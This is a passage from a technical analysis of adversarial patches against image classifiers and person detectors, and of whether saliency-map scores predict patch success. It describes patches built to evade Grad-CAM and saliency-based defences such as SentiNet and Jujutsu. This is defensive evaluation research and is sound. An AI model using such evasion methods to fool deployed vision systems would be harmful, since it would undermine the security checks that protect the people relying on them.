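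For 1,000 frames, RISE needs 8 million runs of a ResNet-50, while a flip rate needs 2,000. An evaluator who needs only the patch's effect, not a full map, can cover just the patch and a few other regions. If a service returns only its top class, the evaluator can record 1 when that is the chosen class and 0 otherwise, but the map will be coarser.

### The saliency share and its variants

The saliency share is the fraction of a map's total value that lies inside the patch. If $P$ is the set of patch pixels, then:

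$$\sigma = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} S_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, call this measure the energy ratio. They put 64-by-64-pixel patches in a corner of ImageNet pictures and made Grad-CAM maps for the class that a VGG19 network predicted with the patch. Ordinary targeted patches had an average energy ratio of 76.26%, and untargeted ones 50.87%, although both kinds changed nearly every prediction. Targeted patches had ratios of 61.9% on ResNet-34 and 71.3% on DenseNet-121.

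These percentages need a correction for area. A patch that covers 10% of a picture has a share of 0.10 if the map is uniform, so a share of 0.10 is no sign of special influence. With $u$ for the patch's fraction of the picture, there are two simple corrections:

$$\text{Relative saliency} = \frac{\sigma}{u}, \qquad \text{Excess share} = \frac{\sigma - u}{1 - u}$$

Subramanya and colleagues' patches cover 8.2% of the picture. On VGG19, the targeted patches' share of the saliency is therefore 9.3 times what a uniform map would give (their relative saliency), and their excess share is 0.74. For the untargeted patches, the figures are 6.2 and 0.47. The excess share is easier to compare between patch sizes because it is 0 for a uniform map and never exceeds 1. The maximum relative saliency is $1/u$, so it depends on patch size and is 10 for a patch that covers 10% of the picture and 50 for one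 that covers 2%.

Neither formula corrects for position. Saliency maps usually concentrate on the main object, so a region in the middle of the picture may have a large share even without a patch. Subtracting the share of a control patch at the same position corrects for both area and position, and also removes the effect of covering the object.

**Mean saliency inside the patch** is the patch's total saliency divided by its number of pixels. Dividing this mean by the mean of the whole map gives the relative saliency. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) uses a similar measure. It sums a gradient map in windows of 20 by 20 pixels and masks every window whose total exceeds a threshold. Because the windows are all the same size, ranking them by sum or by mean gives the same order. The method needs no class label because it uses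 the gradients of an error measure that rises when a patch breaks the consistency between video frames.

A raw mean also depends on the map's overall strength. With two classes, the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.0475 at a probability of 0.95 and about 0.001 at 0.999, so a more confident prediction can have a mean saliency almost 50 times smaller. The factor is the same for every pixel, so it cancels out of the saliency share.

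**Overlap** is the fraction of the $k$ most salient pixels that fall inside the patch, where $k$ is the number of pixels in the patch. It ignores the exact saliency values. A map unrelated to the patch would score about $u$ on average. A cruder version checks only whether the map's highest point is inside the patch. Petsiuk and colleagues use this "pointing game" for ordinary objects, which requires people to draw boxes around them. Patches don't need these boxes because the evaluator already knows where the patch is.

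*IAP*, whose patches are designed to be hard to see, measures how often the highest point of a Grad-CAM map falls outside the patch. This happened in 53.70% of patched pictures on ResNet-50 and in over 70% on the other networks. With patches that cover 14% of the picture, a random point would fall outside the patch 86% of the time. The highest point fell inside the patch about 3.3 times as often as chance on ResNet-50, and at most 2.1 times as often on the others.

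**Map change** compares the maps made before and after patching. Subramanya and colleagues scale each map so that it sums to one and compute the histogram intersection. Taken position by position, that is:

$$I = \sum_i \min(S_i, S'_i)$$

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no salient position in common. For a standard attack with faint noise over the whole image, the average score was 0.77 when both maps explained the class predicted on the clean picture. A blank square would also change the map, so this score needs a control patch as much as the flip rate does.

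### A worked example with four regions

Suppose a picture shows a banana, a notebook and a patch on a table, and the classifier reports "toaster" with a probability of 0.95. The evaluator covers each of four regions in turn:

| Covered region | Share of the picture | Probability of "toaster" | Drop | Probability of "banana" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.95 | – | 0.03 | – |
| Patch | 10% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.77 |
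| Banana | 30% | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Notebook | 30% | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Rest of the table | 30% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

For "toaster", the drops add up to 0.88, and the patch's share is 0.85/0.88, or about 0.97. The patch's area alone would give it a share of 0.10, so the excess share is 0.96.

This calculation treats each drop as the total for its region. Software often gives every pixel the full drop of its region instead, so larger regions count for more. The patch then contributes 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 and the other regions 0.009, which lowers the patch's share to 0.90. Equal-sized windows avoid this ambiguity, but a window that only partly overlaps the patch can still lower the probability, and the map then assigns some of that drop to pixels outside the patch.

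### Choices that change the answer

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods, including occlusion and RISE, differ in only three choices: how they remove part of the input, which output they explain, and how they summarise the effect of each part. Changing any of these choices can change a patch's saliency share, even if the patch and the classifier stay the same.

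The patch's share depends on which class the map explains. In the example, covering the patch raises the probability of "banana", the clean prediction, from 0.03 to 0.80. Because the patch suppresses this class, its drop is negative, and a map that keeps only positive values gives the patch a share of 0 and the banana a share of 1. An evaluator using this map would conclude that the patch had no influence, although the patch gets a share of 0.97 when the map explains the target class.

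Selvaraju and colleagues observed something similar with faint noise. They altered a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still correctly located the evidence for each animal, but they did not show that the prediction had changed.

In object detectors, a patch can even have high saliency for the class it hides. In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) studied patches that stop the YOLO detector from detecting people, and found high Grad-CAM values for "person" inside the patches. YOLO computes one score for whether a box contains any object and another for the object's class. The patches lower the object score, but the Grad-CAM maps are based on the class score. When Liang and colleagues used the maps to find and cover the most salient 15% of each picture, YOLO found the person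 in 46 of 50 pictures where it had found nobody before. The maps helped locate the patches, but the high values did not mean that the patches helped YOLO find people.

Even for a single class, probabilities and logits can give different shares. If the evaluator measures the log-odds of the toaster class, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the patch's share in the example falls from 0.97 to 0.90, because small drops from a high probability count for more on this scale.

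**Negative values.** Input-gradient maps use absolute values, and Grad-CAM discards negative ones. With occlusion, the evaluator chooses how to treat them. For "banana" in the example, the patch's share is 0 if negative drops count as zero and 0.96 with absolute values. Adding up the signed drops gives 1.01, but a share can't exceed 1. Separate maps for positive and negative effects avoid the problem. Selvaraju and colleagues make the negative map by reversing the sign of the gradients, which highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the chosen class. Such a map for "banana" should highlight the patch.

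Covering a region replaces it with something else, and the classifier may react to that fill. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves coarse colours behind. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often reconstruct the missing detail of a small blurred region, so a blurred patch may still affect the output. Liang and colleagues found that grey neutralised their patches better than black or white.

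If the evaluator used a black fill and the probability of "toaster" fell to 0.40 for the patch and to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for the other regions, the patch's share would be 0.55/0.70, or 0.79. Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the rules of probability is to average over plausible contents for the missing region, given the rest of the picture. This is hard to do exactly with photographs. An easier check is to repeat the test with several fills. If the share ranges from 0.79 to 0.97, the evaluator should report that range.

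Suppose a chrome kettle beside the patch is also enough on its own to make the classifier output "toaster". The probability of "toaster" is 0.95 if either is visible and 0.10 if both are hidden. Covering only the patch or only the kettle doesn't change the probability. Every drop is therefore zero, and the saliency share is 0/0, which is undefined.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides credit among contributors, handles this case. It averages the effect of uncovering a region over every order in which the regions could be uncovered. In half of the orders the patch appears before the kettle and adds 0.85, and in the other half it adds nothing. Its value is therefore 0.425, the same as the kettle's, and each has a share of 0.5. Four regions can be covered or uncovered in only 16 combinations, so the exact value is easy to calculate. A 7 by 7 grid has more than 500 trillion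 combinations, so the evaluator has to estimate the value from a sample.

RISE also hides regions in combination, but its raw values make a poor saliency share because regions that have no effect still get values above zero. In a simplified version of the picture without the kettle, the probability of "toaster" is 0.95 whenever the patch is visible and 0.10 whenever it is hidden. RISE gives the patch a value of 0.95 and every other region 0.525, because the patch is visible in half of the masks. If the patch covers 10% of the picture, its share is only 0.17, even though nothing else affects the output.

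This can be corrected without new runs by subtracting the average probability when a pixel is hidden from the average when it is visible. The difference is 0.85 for the patch and zero elsewhere, so the share rises to 1. In the case with the kettle, the difference is 0.425 for each of the two objects, which matches the Shapley value. With real masks, results would only approximate these figures because the masks have gradual transitions and the sample is limited. A finer grid would also help, since a patch that covers 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide is only about the size of one cell in the 7 by 7 grid.

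A patch's share can depend on the kind of map. For targeted patches on GAIN, a network trained with object outlines to produce better Grad-CAM maps, Subramanya and colleagues measured an average share of 37.90% with Grad-CAM and 80.44% with occlusion. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on 2,510 ordinary pictures and found a rank correlation of only 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked all regions in the same order. The other established methods they tested had even lower correlations with occlusion.

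Petsiuk and colleagues compare saliency maps without labels by removing the most salient pixels first and tracking the probability of the predicted class. If the probability falls quickly, the area under its curve is small, which suggests that the map highlighted the pixels that mattered. On ResNet-50, the average area was 0.108 for RISE, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for the sliding window. The test may favour RISE because it sets removed pixels to a constant value, much as RISE does when making its maps. The ranking also may not hold for patched images, since the test used ordinary ImageNet pictures.

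### The Disruption Area Ratio

Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, report a map-change score for patches that hide people from object detectors. Their Disruption Area Ratio is the fraction of a person's box in which the Grad-CAM map differs between the clean and the patched picture. They define it in words and give no threshold for how large a difference must be. With $B$ for the pixels in the box and $\tau$ for such a threshold, one way to write it is:

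$$\text{DAR} = \frac{\left|\{\, i \in B : |S'_i - S_i| > \tau \,\}\right|}{|B|}$$

The threshold matters because an enlarged Grad-CAM map varies smoothly. At a threshold of zero, tiny differences would count, and the ratio could approach 100% for almost any patch.

Tan and colleagues computed the ratio on the 288 test pictures of the Inria Person collection for three patches, each trained against a different set of detectors:

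| Detectors used in training | Disruption Area Ratio (%) |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 60.92 |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with VGG16 | 68.27 |
| All three | 64.96 |

The maps come from a VGG16 classifier trained on ImageNet, not from the detectors under attack. ImageNet has no general "person" class, so the maps cannot explain the detectors' "person" scores. The two patches with higher ratios were the only two trained against a detector built on VGG16, which may explain part of the difference. The patch with the lowest ratio reduced YOLOv3's average precision the most.

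The published measure needs labels, because it uses the true object boxes from the dataset's annotations. An evaluator without annotations could use the boxes the detector predicts on the clean pictures, though this leaves out any person the detector misses. A classifier doesn't predict boxes, so the natural substitute is the whole picture outside the patch. Either version would need a fixed threshold and the ratio for a control patch.

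## Whether saliency scores agree with success on new images

A saliency share takes only a few pictures to compute. If it also predicted how often a patch works on new pictures, an evaluator could use those few to rank twenty patches by how often they would fool the classifier. This would require that patches which draw more saliency also succeed more often. Brown and colleagues similarly suggested that their toaster sticker worked because it was much more salient to the network than real objects. *IAP* notes that many defences search saliency maps for patches on the same assumption.

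Successful patches often stand out in saliency maps. But researchers have made patches that barely appear in the maps and still make the classifier predict the target class on more than 90% of new images.

### The cause on one picture and the success rate on many

A saliency map describes a single image. It can help determine whether a sticker or a chrome kettle in that image made the classifier report "toaster". A success rate measures how often the same sticker changes the answer on new images, and a patch can have a strong effect on one image and none on the next. For example, when Karmon and colleagues moved their single-image patches to other images, the patches failed unless a strip of the original surroundings moved with them. Even a perfect saliency map of the original image would not have revealed that the patches would fail elsewhere without that strip.

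Evaluators who have a clean copy of an image can establish whether the patch changed the prediction without using a saliency map. If they change only the pixels in the patch and the prediction changes, the patch caused it. A control patch shows whether merely covering those pixels would have had the same effect. Subramanya and colleagues use this reasoning to test saliency maps. They know the patch caused the wrong prediction, so a map for that prediction is misleading if it doesn't highlight the patch. Maps are more useful when no clean copy exists, for example when the patch was on a shop's shelf before the camera was installed.

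Ordinary objects can also be highly salient, but they seldom change predictions when copied into other pictures. The defence in *Jujutsu* draws a box around the most salient part of a picture, copies the contents into two other pictures, and raises an alarm if the classifier gives both of them the original picture's class. The researchers tested it with three patch sizes on four image collections. It flagged at least 93% of patched pictures in 11 of the 12 combinations. For clean pictures, the rate was 0% to 9.2%, and most of these false alarms occurred when the box held a whole small object such as a bird. Every box contained the most salient part of its picture, so saliency alone could not identify which contents would change predictions in other pictures.

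### Evidence that saliency and success go together

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, had earlier built a detector that also combines a saliency map with a test on new pictures:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep the region where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum.
2. Make further versions of this region by removing the parts that also matter for other likely classes.
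3. Paste the region onto 100 clean held-out pictures and count how many of them then get the suspicious picture's class.
4. Repeat this with random noise in place of the region's contents, and record the classifier's average confidence.

The noise serves as a control patch. A region is suspicious if it makes the classifier assign many of the 100 pictures to the region's own class, while noise in the same place leaves the classifier confident. The count in step 3 requires no true labels and directly estimates how often the region fools the classifier on new pictures.

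Chou and colleagues placed Brown and colleagues' toaster patch at random positions in 400 ImageNet pictures, covering about a quarter of each. The patch fooled a VGG16 network on 338 of them, and the detector flagged 333 of those 338. The detector also flagged 4.8% of clean pictures. When the researchers used two copies of the patch, the saliency maps located both in 97.4% of cases. In a physical test with a banana next to a printed patch, the network was fooled in all 541 video frames, and the detector caught the patch in 93.7% of them.

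This method detects a patch only if the Grad-CAM region includes enough of it to fool the classifier on other pictures. The results therefore show that this successful universal patch was usually salient. They don't show that a more salient patch is more successful, because the detection rate leaves out the 62 pictures on which the patch failed, and the patch may have been just as salient there.

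Another experiment by Chou and colleagues bears more directly on the claim. They made patches with two competing goals, a high success rate and low Grad-CAM saliency, and varied the weight on each. For every weighting, they tested 40 patches on 100 pictures each. They counted a patch as hidden if it overlapped with the Grad-CAM region by less than half. As the weight on hiding increased, more patches were hidden and fewer fooled the network. With the best weighting, patches were hidden and fooled the network on about 10% of pictures. Chou and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM measures something a patch needs to fool the network.

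*Jujutsu* reports an even steeper trade-off with gradient maps. Patches designed to lower their own saliency succeeded 4.9% of the time on average across the four image collections, compared with 99% for ordinary patches. The 4.9% may understate how often these patches fooled the classifier, because the paper appears to count an attack as successful only if it also gets past the defence. The low-saliency patches were also trained on 200 pictures instead of 2,000, because computing a saliency map at every step was very slow, and this may explain some of the drop.

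In the same study, the defence detected more attacks when the patch succeeded more often, but saliency may not be the reason. On a collection of celebrity faces, the smallest patch succeeded on 83.2% of pictures and the defence detected 69.1% of attacks. The largest patch succeeded on 99.4%, and the defence detected 99.1%. The defence detects a patch only if it works on two new pictures. A patch with an 83.2% chance on each will work on both about 69% of the time, even if the saliency map locates it perfectly. The lower detection rate is therefore no evidence that the smaller patch was less salient.

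The trade-offs also depend on how well the researchers searched. If they find no patch that is both hidden and successful, none may exist, or a better search might find one. If even one group finds such a patch, high saliency is not necessary for success.

### Successful patches that the maps do not highlight

Subramanya and colleagues succeeded on several networks. They compared ordinary targeted patches with concealed ones, designed to have low Grad-CAM saliency for the target class. A uniform map would give each patch a saliency share of 8.2%. The last row of the table gives average results for 20 universal patches, one for each target class, tested on new pictures. For the other rows, they made a separate patch for each picture. All figures are in per cent.

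| Network | Saliency share, ordinary | Saliency share, concealed | Target hit rate, ordinary | Target hit rate, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3 | 6.8 | 99.98 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9 | 8.2 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3 | 5.3 | 99.9 | 93.6 |
| GAIN | 37.9 | 3.2 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| GAIN, universal patches | 69.6 | 0.9 | 98.8 | 93.6 |

Concealing targeted patches lowered their success rate by 22 percentage points on VGG19 but did not lower it on GAIN. The drop on VGG19 is much smaller when measured by flip rate. Concealed patches there changed 97.05% of predictions, but about a fifth of the images ended up in a class that was neither the original nor the target. Concealment did not reduce the flip rate of untargeted patches. The concealed ones had a saliency share of only 2.6% and changed 99.95% of predictions, compared with 99.94% for ordinary ones.

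The universal patches matter most for predicting success on new images. Concealing them reduced their average saliency share from 69.6% to 0.9% and their average hit rate by about five points. Almost two-thirds of that drop in hit rate comes from one patch, aimed at "cow", which fell from 100% to 34.3%. Five concealed patches had higher hit rates than their ordinary counterparts, including the one aimed at "bus", with 99.9% compared with 92.6%.

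Some ordinary patches had low shares without any attempt to hide them. The "bus" patch had a share of 0.0%, and the "potted plant" patch had a share of 1.1% and a hit rate of 98.7%. An evaluator who used Grad-CAM to decide which patches to test would have discarded both.

These results also weaken another of Chou and colleagues' conclusions. They had tried to make a patch in one corner of a picture produce a chosen Grad-CAM pattern in another corner, and when this failed, they judged that misdirecting the map was infeasible. Subramanya and colleagues partly succeeded. With a patch in the top left corner, they raised the top right corner's share of the map from 1.65% to 7.57%, close to its share in a uniform map. The patch kept a share of 15%, and its hit rate was 83.5%.

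Karmon and colleagues had already used gradients to question the link between saliency and success. They made small changes across the whole of each patched image, moving it either towards the original class or away from the target class, until the network classified it correctly. They then added up the sizes of the changes at each pixel and looked for the patch-sized window (42 by 42 pixels) where the changes were greatest. If the network's gradients identified the patch as the cause of the error, that window should usually overlap with the patch.

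The most active window rarely overlapped with the patch. Karmon and colleagues tested two sets of 14 universal patches, only one of which kept pixel values within the normal range. They placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 held-out pictures, giving 1,400 combinations per set. They chose the most active window either by its total change or by its largest single value. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which that window overlapped with the patch.

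| Patch pixel values | Direction of correction | Window with largest total | Window with largest single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range | Towards the original class | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Normal range | Away from the target | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Unrestricted | Towards the original class | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Unrestricted | Away from the target | 0.13 | 0.5 |

A window placed at random would overlap with the corner patch about 2.7% of the time. The normal-range patches therefore reached about twice the chance level by total change, and the unrestricted patches fell far below it. But the unrestricted patches were more successful, with a target hit rate of 89% compared with 74.1% for the normal-range patches, so ranking the two sets by their gradients would have put them in the wrong order.

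Including pictures on which the patch failed cannot explain the low percentages. The unrestricted patches changed the original prediction on all 100 test pictures for every target class, yet they had the lowest overlap by total change. However, gradients tend to concentrate on the main object, so a control patch in the same corner would be a fairer baseline than a random window.

In the Grad-CAM test in *IAP*, the patches drew far less attention than one would expect from their success rate. The map's highest point usually lay outside the patch, though it fell inside more often than expected by chance. Yet the patches produced the target class on more than 99% of ImageNet pictures with each of the four networks tested.

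The same study provides indirect evidence from defences such as DW, which scans a saliency map and removes the pixels that appear important. Against an undefended ResNet-50, Brown and colleagues' type of patch succeeded 99.1% of the time, Karmon and colleagues' 100% and *IAP*'s own 99.5%. With DW in place, the rates were 1.4%, 54.0% and 89.8%. Patches with almost equal success can therefore differ greatly in how well a saliency-based defence removes them. But success against DW is only a rough substitute for a saliency score, because some patches may still work after losing part of their pixels.

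The study's results against *Jujutsu* are weaker evidence about saliency, despite the more dramatic success rates of 0.0% for Brown and colleagues' type of patch and 99.8% for *IAP*'s. *Jujutsu* also requires the suspicious region to fool the classifier on other pictures, while *IAP* makes a separate patch for each picture. Such a patch could pass the defence even if the saliency map located it exactly.

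Saliency can also change while the prediction stays the same. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, tested this on three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Their method, X-Shift, makes small changes to scattered pixels. In one example, the saliency map moved from a bench to an unrelated part of the image, but the model still predicted "bench". On ImageNet, the most salient regions before and after the change had an overlap of 0.45 to 0.55 (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). No class probability moved by more than 0.004. The maps changed less on Flickr30k, another image collection, where the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87.

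X-Shift supports a narrower conclusion than the patch experiments. Its maps show how closely the features of each image tile match a piece of text, while CLIP's prediction comes from a single summary of the whole image. The tile features can therefore change without much effect on the prediction. In addition, the tests of whether the changes carried over to other versions of CLIP used maps for the attack's target concept, such as "ground", rather than the predicted class, so a changed map for "ground" is consistent with an unchanged prediction of "bench".

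Subramanya and colleagues raise another objection to experiments of this kind. Changes spread over the whole picture may create real evidence for the same class in a new place, and the saliency map should then move. A patch cannot create such evidence elsewhere, because the attacker changes nothing outside it. X-Shift shows that an evaluator cannot infer a change in output from a change in saliency, but it does not test whether more salient patches succeed more often.

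### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the saliency maps. Gradients inside a patch can be small even when covering the patch would restore the classifier's original answer. This seems especially likely for unrestricted patches, whose values lie far outside the range of ordinary pixels. It could explain why Karmon and colleagues found that the maps overlapped least with their most successful patches, though they did not run an occlusion test to confirm it.

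Subramanya and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion. Their concealed patches on GAIN had a share of 3.2% with Grad-CAM and 31.6% with occlusion, which are 0.4 and 3.9 times the share that a uniform map would give a patch of that area. The Grad-CAM figure suggests that the patch had almost no influence, while the occlusion figure suggests that it had a good deal. Ordinary patches had a higher occlusion share, 80.4%, so the concealment partly carried over to a map that it was not designed to fool.

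Processing affects saliency scores even when the type of map stays the same. *Jujutsu* detected 98.4% of attacks with a patch covering 10% of the picture when it used its smoothing step, and 91.9% when it didn't. Skipping the smoothing made the patch seem less salient on some pictures, although neither the patch nor its success had changed.

Larger patches tend to have both a larger saliency share and a higher success rate, so the two measures will tend to agree in any comparison across sizes. Patch sizes in the studies ranged from 2% of the picture in Karmon and colleagues' tests to about 25% in Chou and colleagues' detector test. *Jujutsu* tested that detector on ImageNet against patches of 5% to 7%, and it caught 73% of them, compared with 98.5% in the original test. The paper attributes the drop to the step that removes regions shared with other classes, which can also remove the patch.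 The two tests also used different networks, so size is probably only part of the explanation.

Whether saliency agrees with success depends more on the purpose of the patch. Ordinary patches come from a search for a high success rate alone, and they are often salient. Concealed patches come from a search that also penalises saliency. If a test contains only ordinary patches, saliency may be a fair guide to success, but an attacker who knows about the test can make saliency useless by concealing the patch. An owner who finds a sticker in the shop does not know which kind it is.

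Targeted and untargeted patches can differ as well. On VGG19, the average share for ordinary untargeted patches was about 25 points below that for targeted ones. *Jujutsu* located only a little over 68% of untargeted patches. This is probably because an untargeted patch can push a picture into a similar class. If the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, much of the evidence for "wolf" still comes from the dog, so a map for "wolf" will highlight the dog. The choice of class for the map may therefore explain part of the difference between studies, although it made little difference in Karmon and colleagues' experiment, where corrections towards the original class and away from the target gave nearly the same overlap.

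Finally, the average saliency share depends on which pictures it includes. Suppose that every patch has a share of 0.90 on pictures where it succeeds and 0.20 where it fails. A patch that succeeds on 80% of pictures then averages 0.76 over all pictures, and one that succeeds on 30% averages 0.41. The average over all pictures therefore agrees perfectly with the success rate, but the average over successes is 0.90 for both patches and shows no relation to it.

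The agreement in the first case is real but uninformative, because the average share repeats the success rate on the same pictures. Using a map for the predicted class strengthens this effect, since when the patch fails, the map explains "banana" and highlights the banana. A map for the target class explains the same class whether or not the patch succeeds. It is safest to report the average over all pictures along with separate averages for successes and failures.

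### Ranking patches on two sets of images

To test the claim fairly, an evaluator needs many patches and two sets of images:

1. Collect patches of one size, including weak ones, and fix the rule for placing them.
2. Split the unlabelled images into sets A and B, neither of which anyone used to make or choose the patches.
3. On set A, compute each patch's average saliency share for a class fixed in advance, and subtract the share of a control patch at the same position.
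4. On set B, measure each patch's target hit rate, or its excess flip rate if the patches are untargeted.
5. Rank the patches by both scores and compare the rankings.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If no patches tie, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of patch $i$. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ranks suit this purpose because the saliency shares only have to put the patches in the same order as the success rates. A share of 0.80 does not have to correspond to a success rate of 80%.

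An invented case with five patches shows the calculation:

| Patch | Success on set B | Rank | Saliency share on set A | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 4 | 9 |
| P2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| P3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| P4 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.85 | 3 | 1 |
| P5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is $1 - 72/120 = 0.4$. An evaluator who used saliency to choose the most dangerous patch would pick P2 and rank P1, which is actually the most dangerous, fourth.

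Five patches are far too few for a conclusion. If the two scores were unrelated, 31 of the 120 possible orderings would still give a correlation of 0.4 or more, which is a chance of 26%. An approximate 95% interval is:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}\right)$$

With five patches, a rank correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.76 to 0.95. The interval lies entirely above zero only with 26 or more patches, and with 100 it runs from 0.22 to 0.56. Testing each patch on more images makes its score more precise, but 20 patches tested on 1,000 images each still provide only 20 pairs of ranks.

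Leaving out weak patches can reverse the result. Without P5, the correlation among the other four patches is −0.2. Attack and defence studies routinely leave out weak patches because their purpose is to study attacks that work. *Jujutsu* excluded patches covering less than 5% of the picture because they failed too often, and for each patch it kept the version with the highest success rate. A test limited to such patches provides little evidence about whether saliency separates strong patches from weak ones.

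None of the studies discussed in this section set out to run this test, but Subramanya and colleagues published figures that allow something close to it. They give the saliency share and target hit rate for each of the 20 ordinary universal patches on GAIN. Patches with more saliency tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation, allowing for ties, of 0.73 (approximate interval 0.42 to 0.89). For the 20 concealed patches, the correlation is 0.05 (−0.41 to 0.49), which shows no visible relationship between saliency and success.

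The correlation of 0.73 needs some caution. Fifteen of the 20 ordinary patches had hit rates of 99% or higher, so much of the ranking depends on tiny differences, such as the three pictures per thousand that separate 99.5% from 99.8%. Both scores also seem to come from the same pictures, so the correlation doesn't test whether saliency on one set predicts success on another. Failed attacks on those pictures are unlikely to have produced much of the correlation, since even the least successful patch reached its target on 92.6% of them. The larger problem is that all 20 patches were strong, and the result may not hold across a range that includes weak or useless ones.

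The choice of images for the two sets matters too. Karmon and colleagues found that the network gave their "iPod" patch's target class an average probability of 0.91 on pictures of bananas but 0.01 on pictures of bullet trains. If set A were mostly fruit and set B mostly trains, even a perfect measure of the patch's effect on set A would poorly predict its effect on set B. Sets with a similar mix of scenes can be used to test whether saliency predicts success at all, and a further set from another camera or location can be used to test whether the prediction also holds there.

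A positive correlation would not be enough to justify using saliency. Anyone who can compute a patch's saliency share on set A can also count its successes there, and that count may predict success on set B better. Fooling rates for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal noise, for example, barely fell on new images. With five frames, the count has only six possible values, so many patches will tie and a continuous score could help separate them. But the margin change is also continuous, and it comes from the same two classifier runs used to detect a flip. The saliency share is worth the extra computation only if it ranks the patches on set B better than both of these simpler scores from set A.

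## What patch tests show about the image regions a classifier uses

A saliency share describes a patch at one position in a picture. An evaluator can also move the patch across the picture and record the classifier's prediction at every position. The resulting vulnerability map shows how often, or how strongly, the patch changes the output at each position.

Such a map doesn't reliably show which parts of an image the classifier uses, because a patch adds new content as well as hiding part of the picture. The new content can change the prediction even from a corner that the classifier otherwise ignores. If a sticker changes the answer when it is on a dog's head but not when it is on the grass, the classifier may recognise dogs by their heads, but the sticker's own content may also have caused the change.

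### Vulnerability maps and occlusion maps

For a single picture, the simplest vulnerability map has a 1 wherever the patch flips the prediction and a 0 everywhere else. Averaging these maps over many pictures gives a flip rate for each position:

$$V(k, l) = \Pr[f(x'_{k,l}) \neq f(x)]$$

Here $x'_{k,l}$ is picture $x$ with the patch centred at column $k$ and row $l$. A graded version instead records how much the probability of the clean prediction falls.

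Sliding a plain square across an image and measuring how the classifier's output changes at each position gives an occlusion map. The square adds little content, so a large change mostly means that it covered something the classifier used. With an adversarial patch, the same change could come from covering part of the image, from the patch's pattern, or from both.

Suppose a classifier reports "banana" with a lead of 3 logits over "toaster". Covering the banana lowers the lead by 2, and covering the table doesn't change it. An adversarial pattern lowers the lead by a further amount, which for simplicity is the same at every position:

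| Pattern's own effect | Lead with the patch on the banana | Lead with the patch on the table | Where the prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain square) | 1 | 3 | Nowhere |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Nowhere |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | On the banana |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | Everywhere |

The classifier depends on the banana equally in all four rows, but a map of flips shows that dependence only for the medium-strength pattern. A map of the lead would show the same 2-logit difference between banana and table in every row.

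Averaging maps over many pictures makes them harder to interpret, because objects appear in different places. ImageNet photographs often have the main object near the middle, so a bright area in the middle of an averaged map may only reflect how photographers frame their subjects. A fixed shop camera avoids this problem because each position in the image always shows the same piece of shelf.

### PatchMap

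In 2025, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* introduced PatchMap, the largest set of vulnerability maps discussed here. The researchers pasted patches from ImageNet-Patch at every second pixel, horizontally and vertically, in widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels. On an image 224 pixels wide, this gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. At each position, they recorded a ResNet-50's predicted class and confidence.

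The size of the experiment is harder to establish. The text describes ten patches on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which would take about 19 billion classifier runs. The stated totals are far smaller: more than 150 million in the abstract, 110 million in the description of the dataset and more than 100 million in the conclusion. A table in the journal version explains the largest of these, because it lists only 2,000 images and two patches, "plate" and "electric guitar":

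$$2{,}000 \times 2 \times 3 \times 12{,}544 = 150{,}528{,}000$$

The figure of 110 million probably leaves out positions where the patch would stick out of the frame. A patch 50 pixels wide fits at about 7,700 positions, one of 25 pixels at about 10,000 and one of 10 pixels at about 11,600, which makes roughly 117 million runs for two patches and 2,000 images. Skipping the other positions removes only about a fifth of the total, and running pictures in batches doesn't reduce the number that need a prediction. These two steps therefore can't account for the reduction from 19 billion placements to 110 million, as they do according to the text, and the published maps almost certainly cover two patches and 2,000 images.

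Only a preliminary test on 50 images used all ten patches. Depending on the patch, 76% to 94% of the images had at least one position where the patch caused an error. The researchers kept the two patches with the highest scores, so PatchMap describes unusually effective ones. "Plate" scored one percentage point higher than "typewriter", which is less than one image out of 50. The scores of the two chosen patches also match the main results to two decimals, so there is some doubt whether the main figures come from 2,000 images or from these 50.

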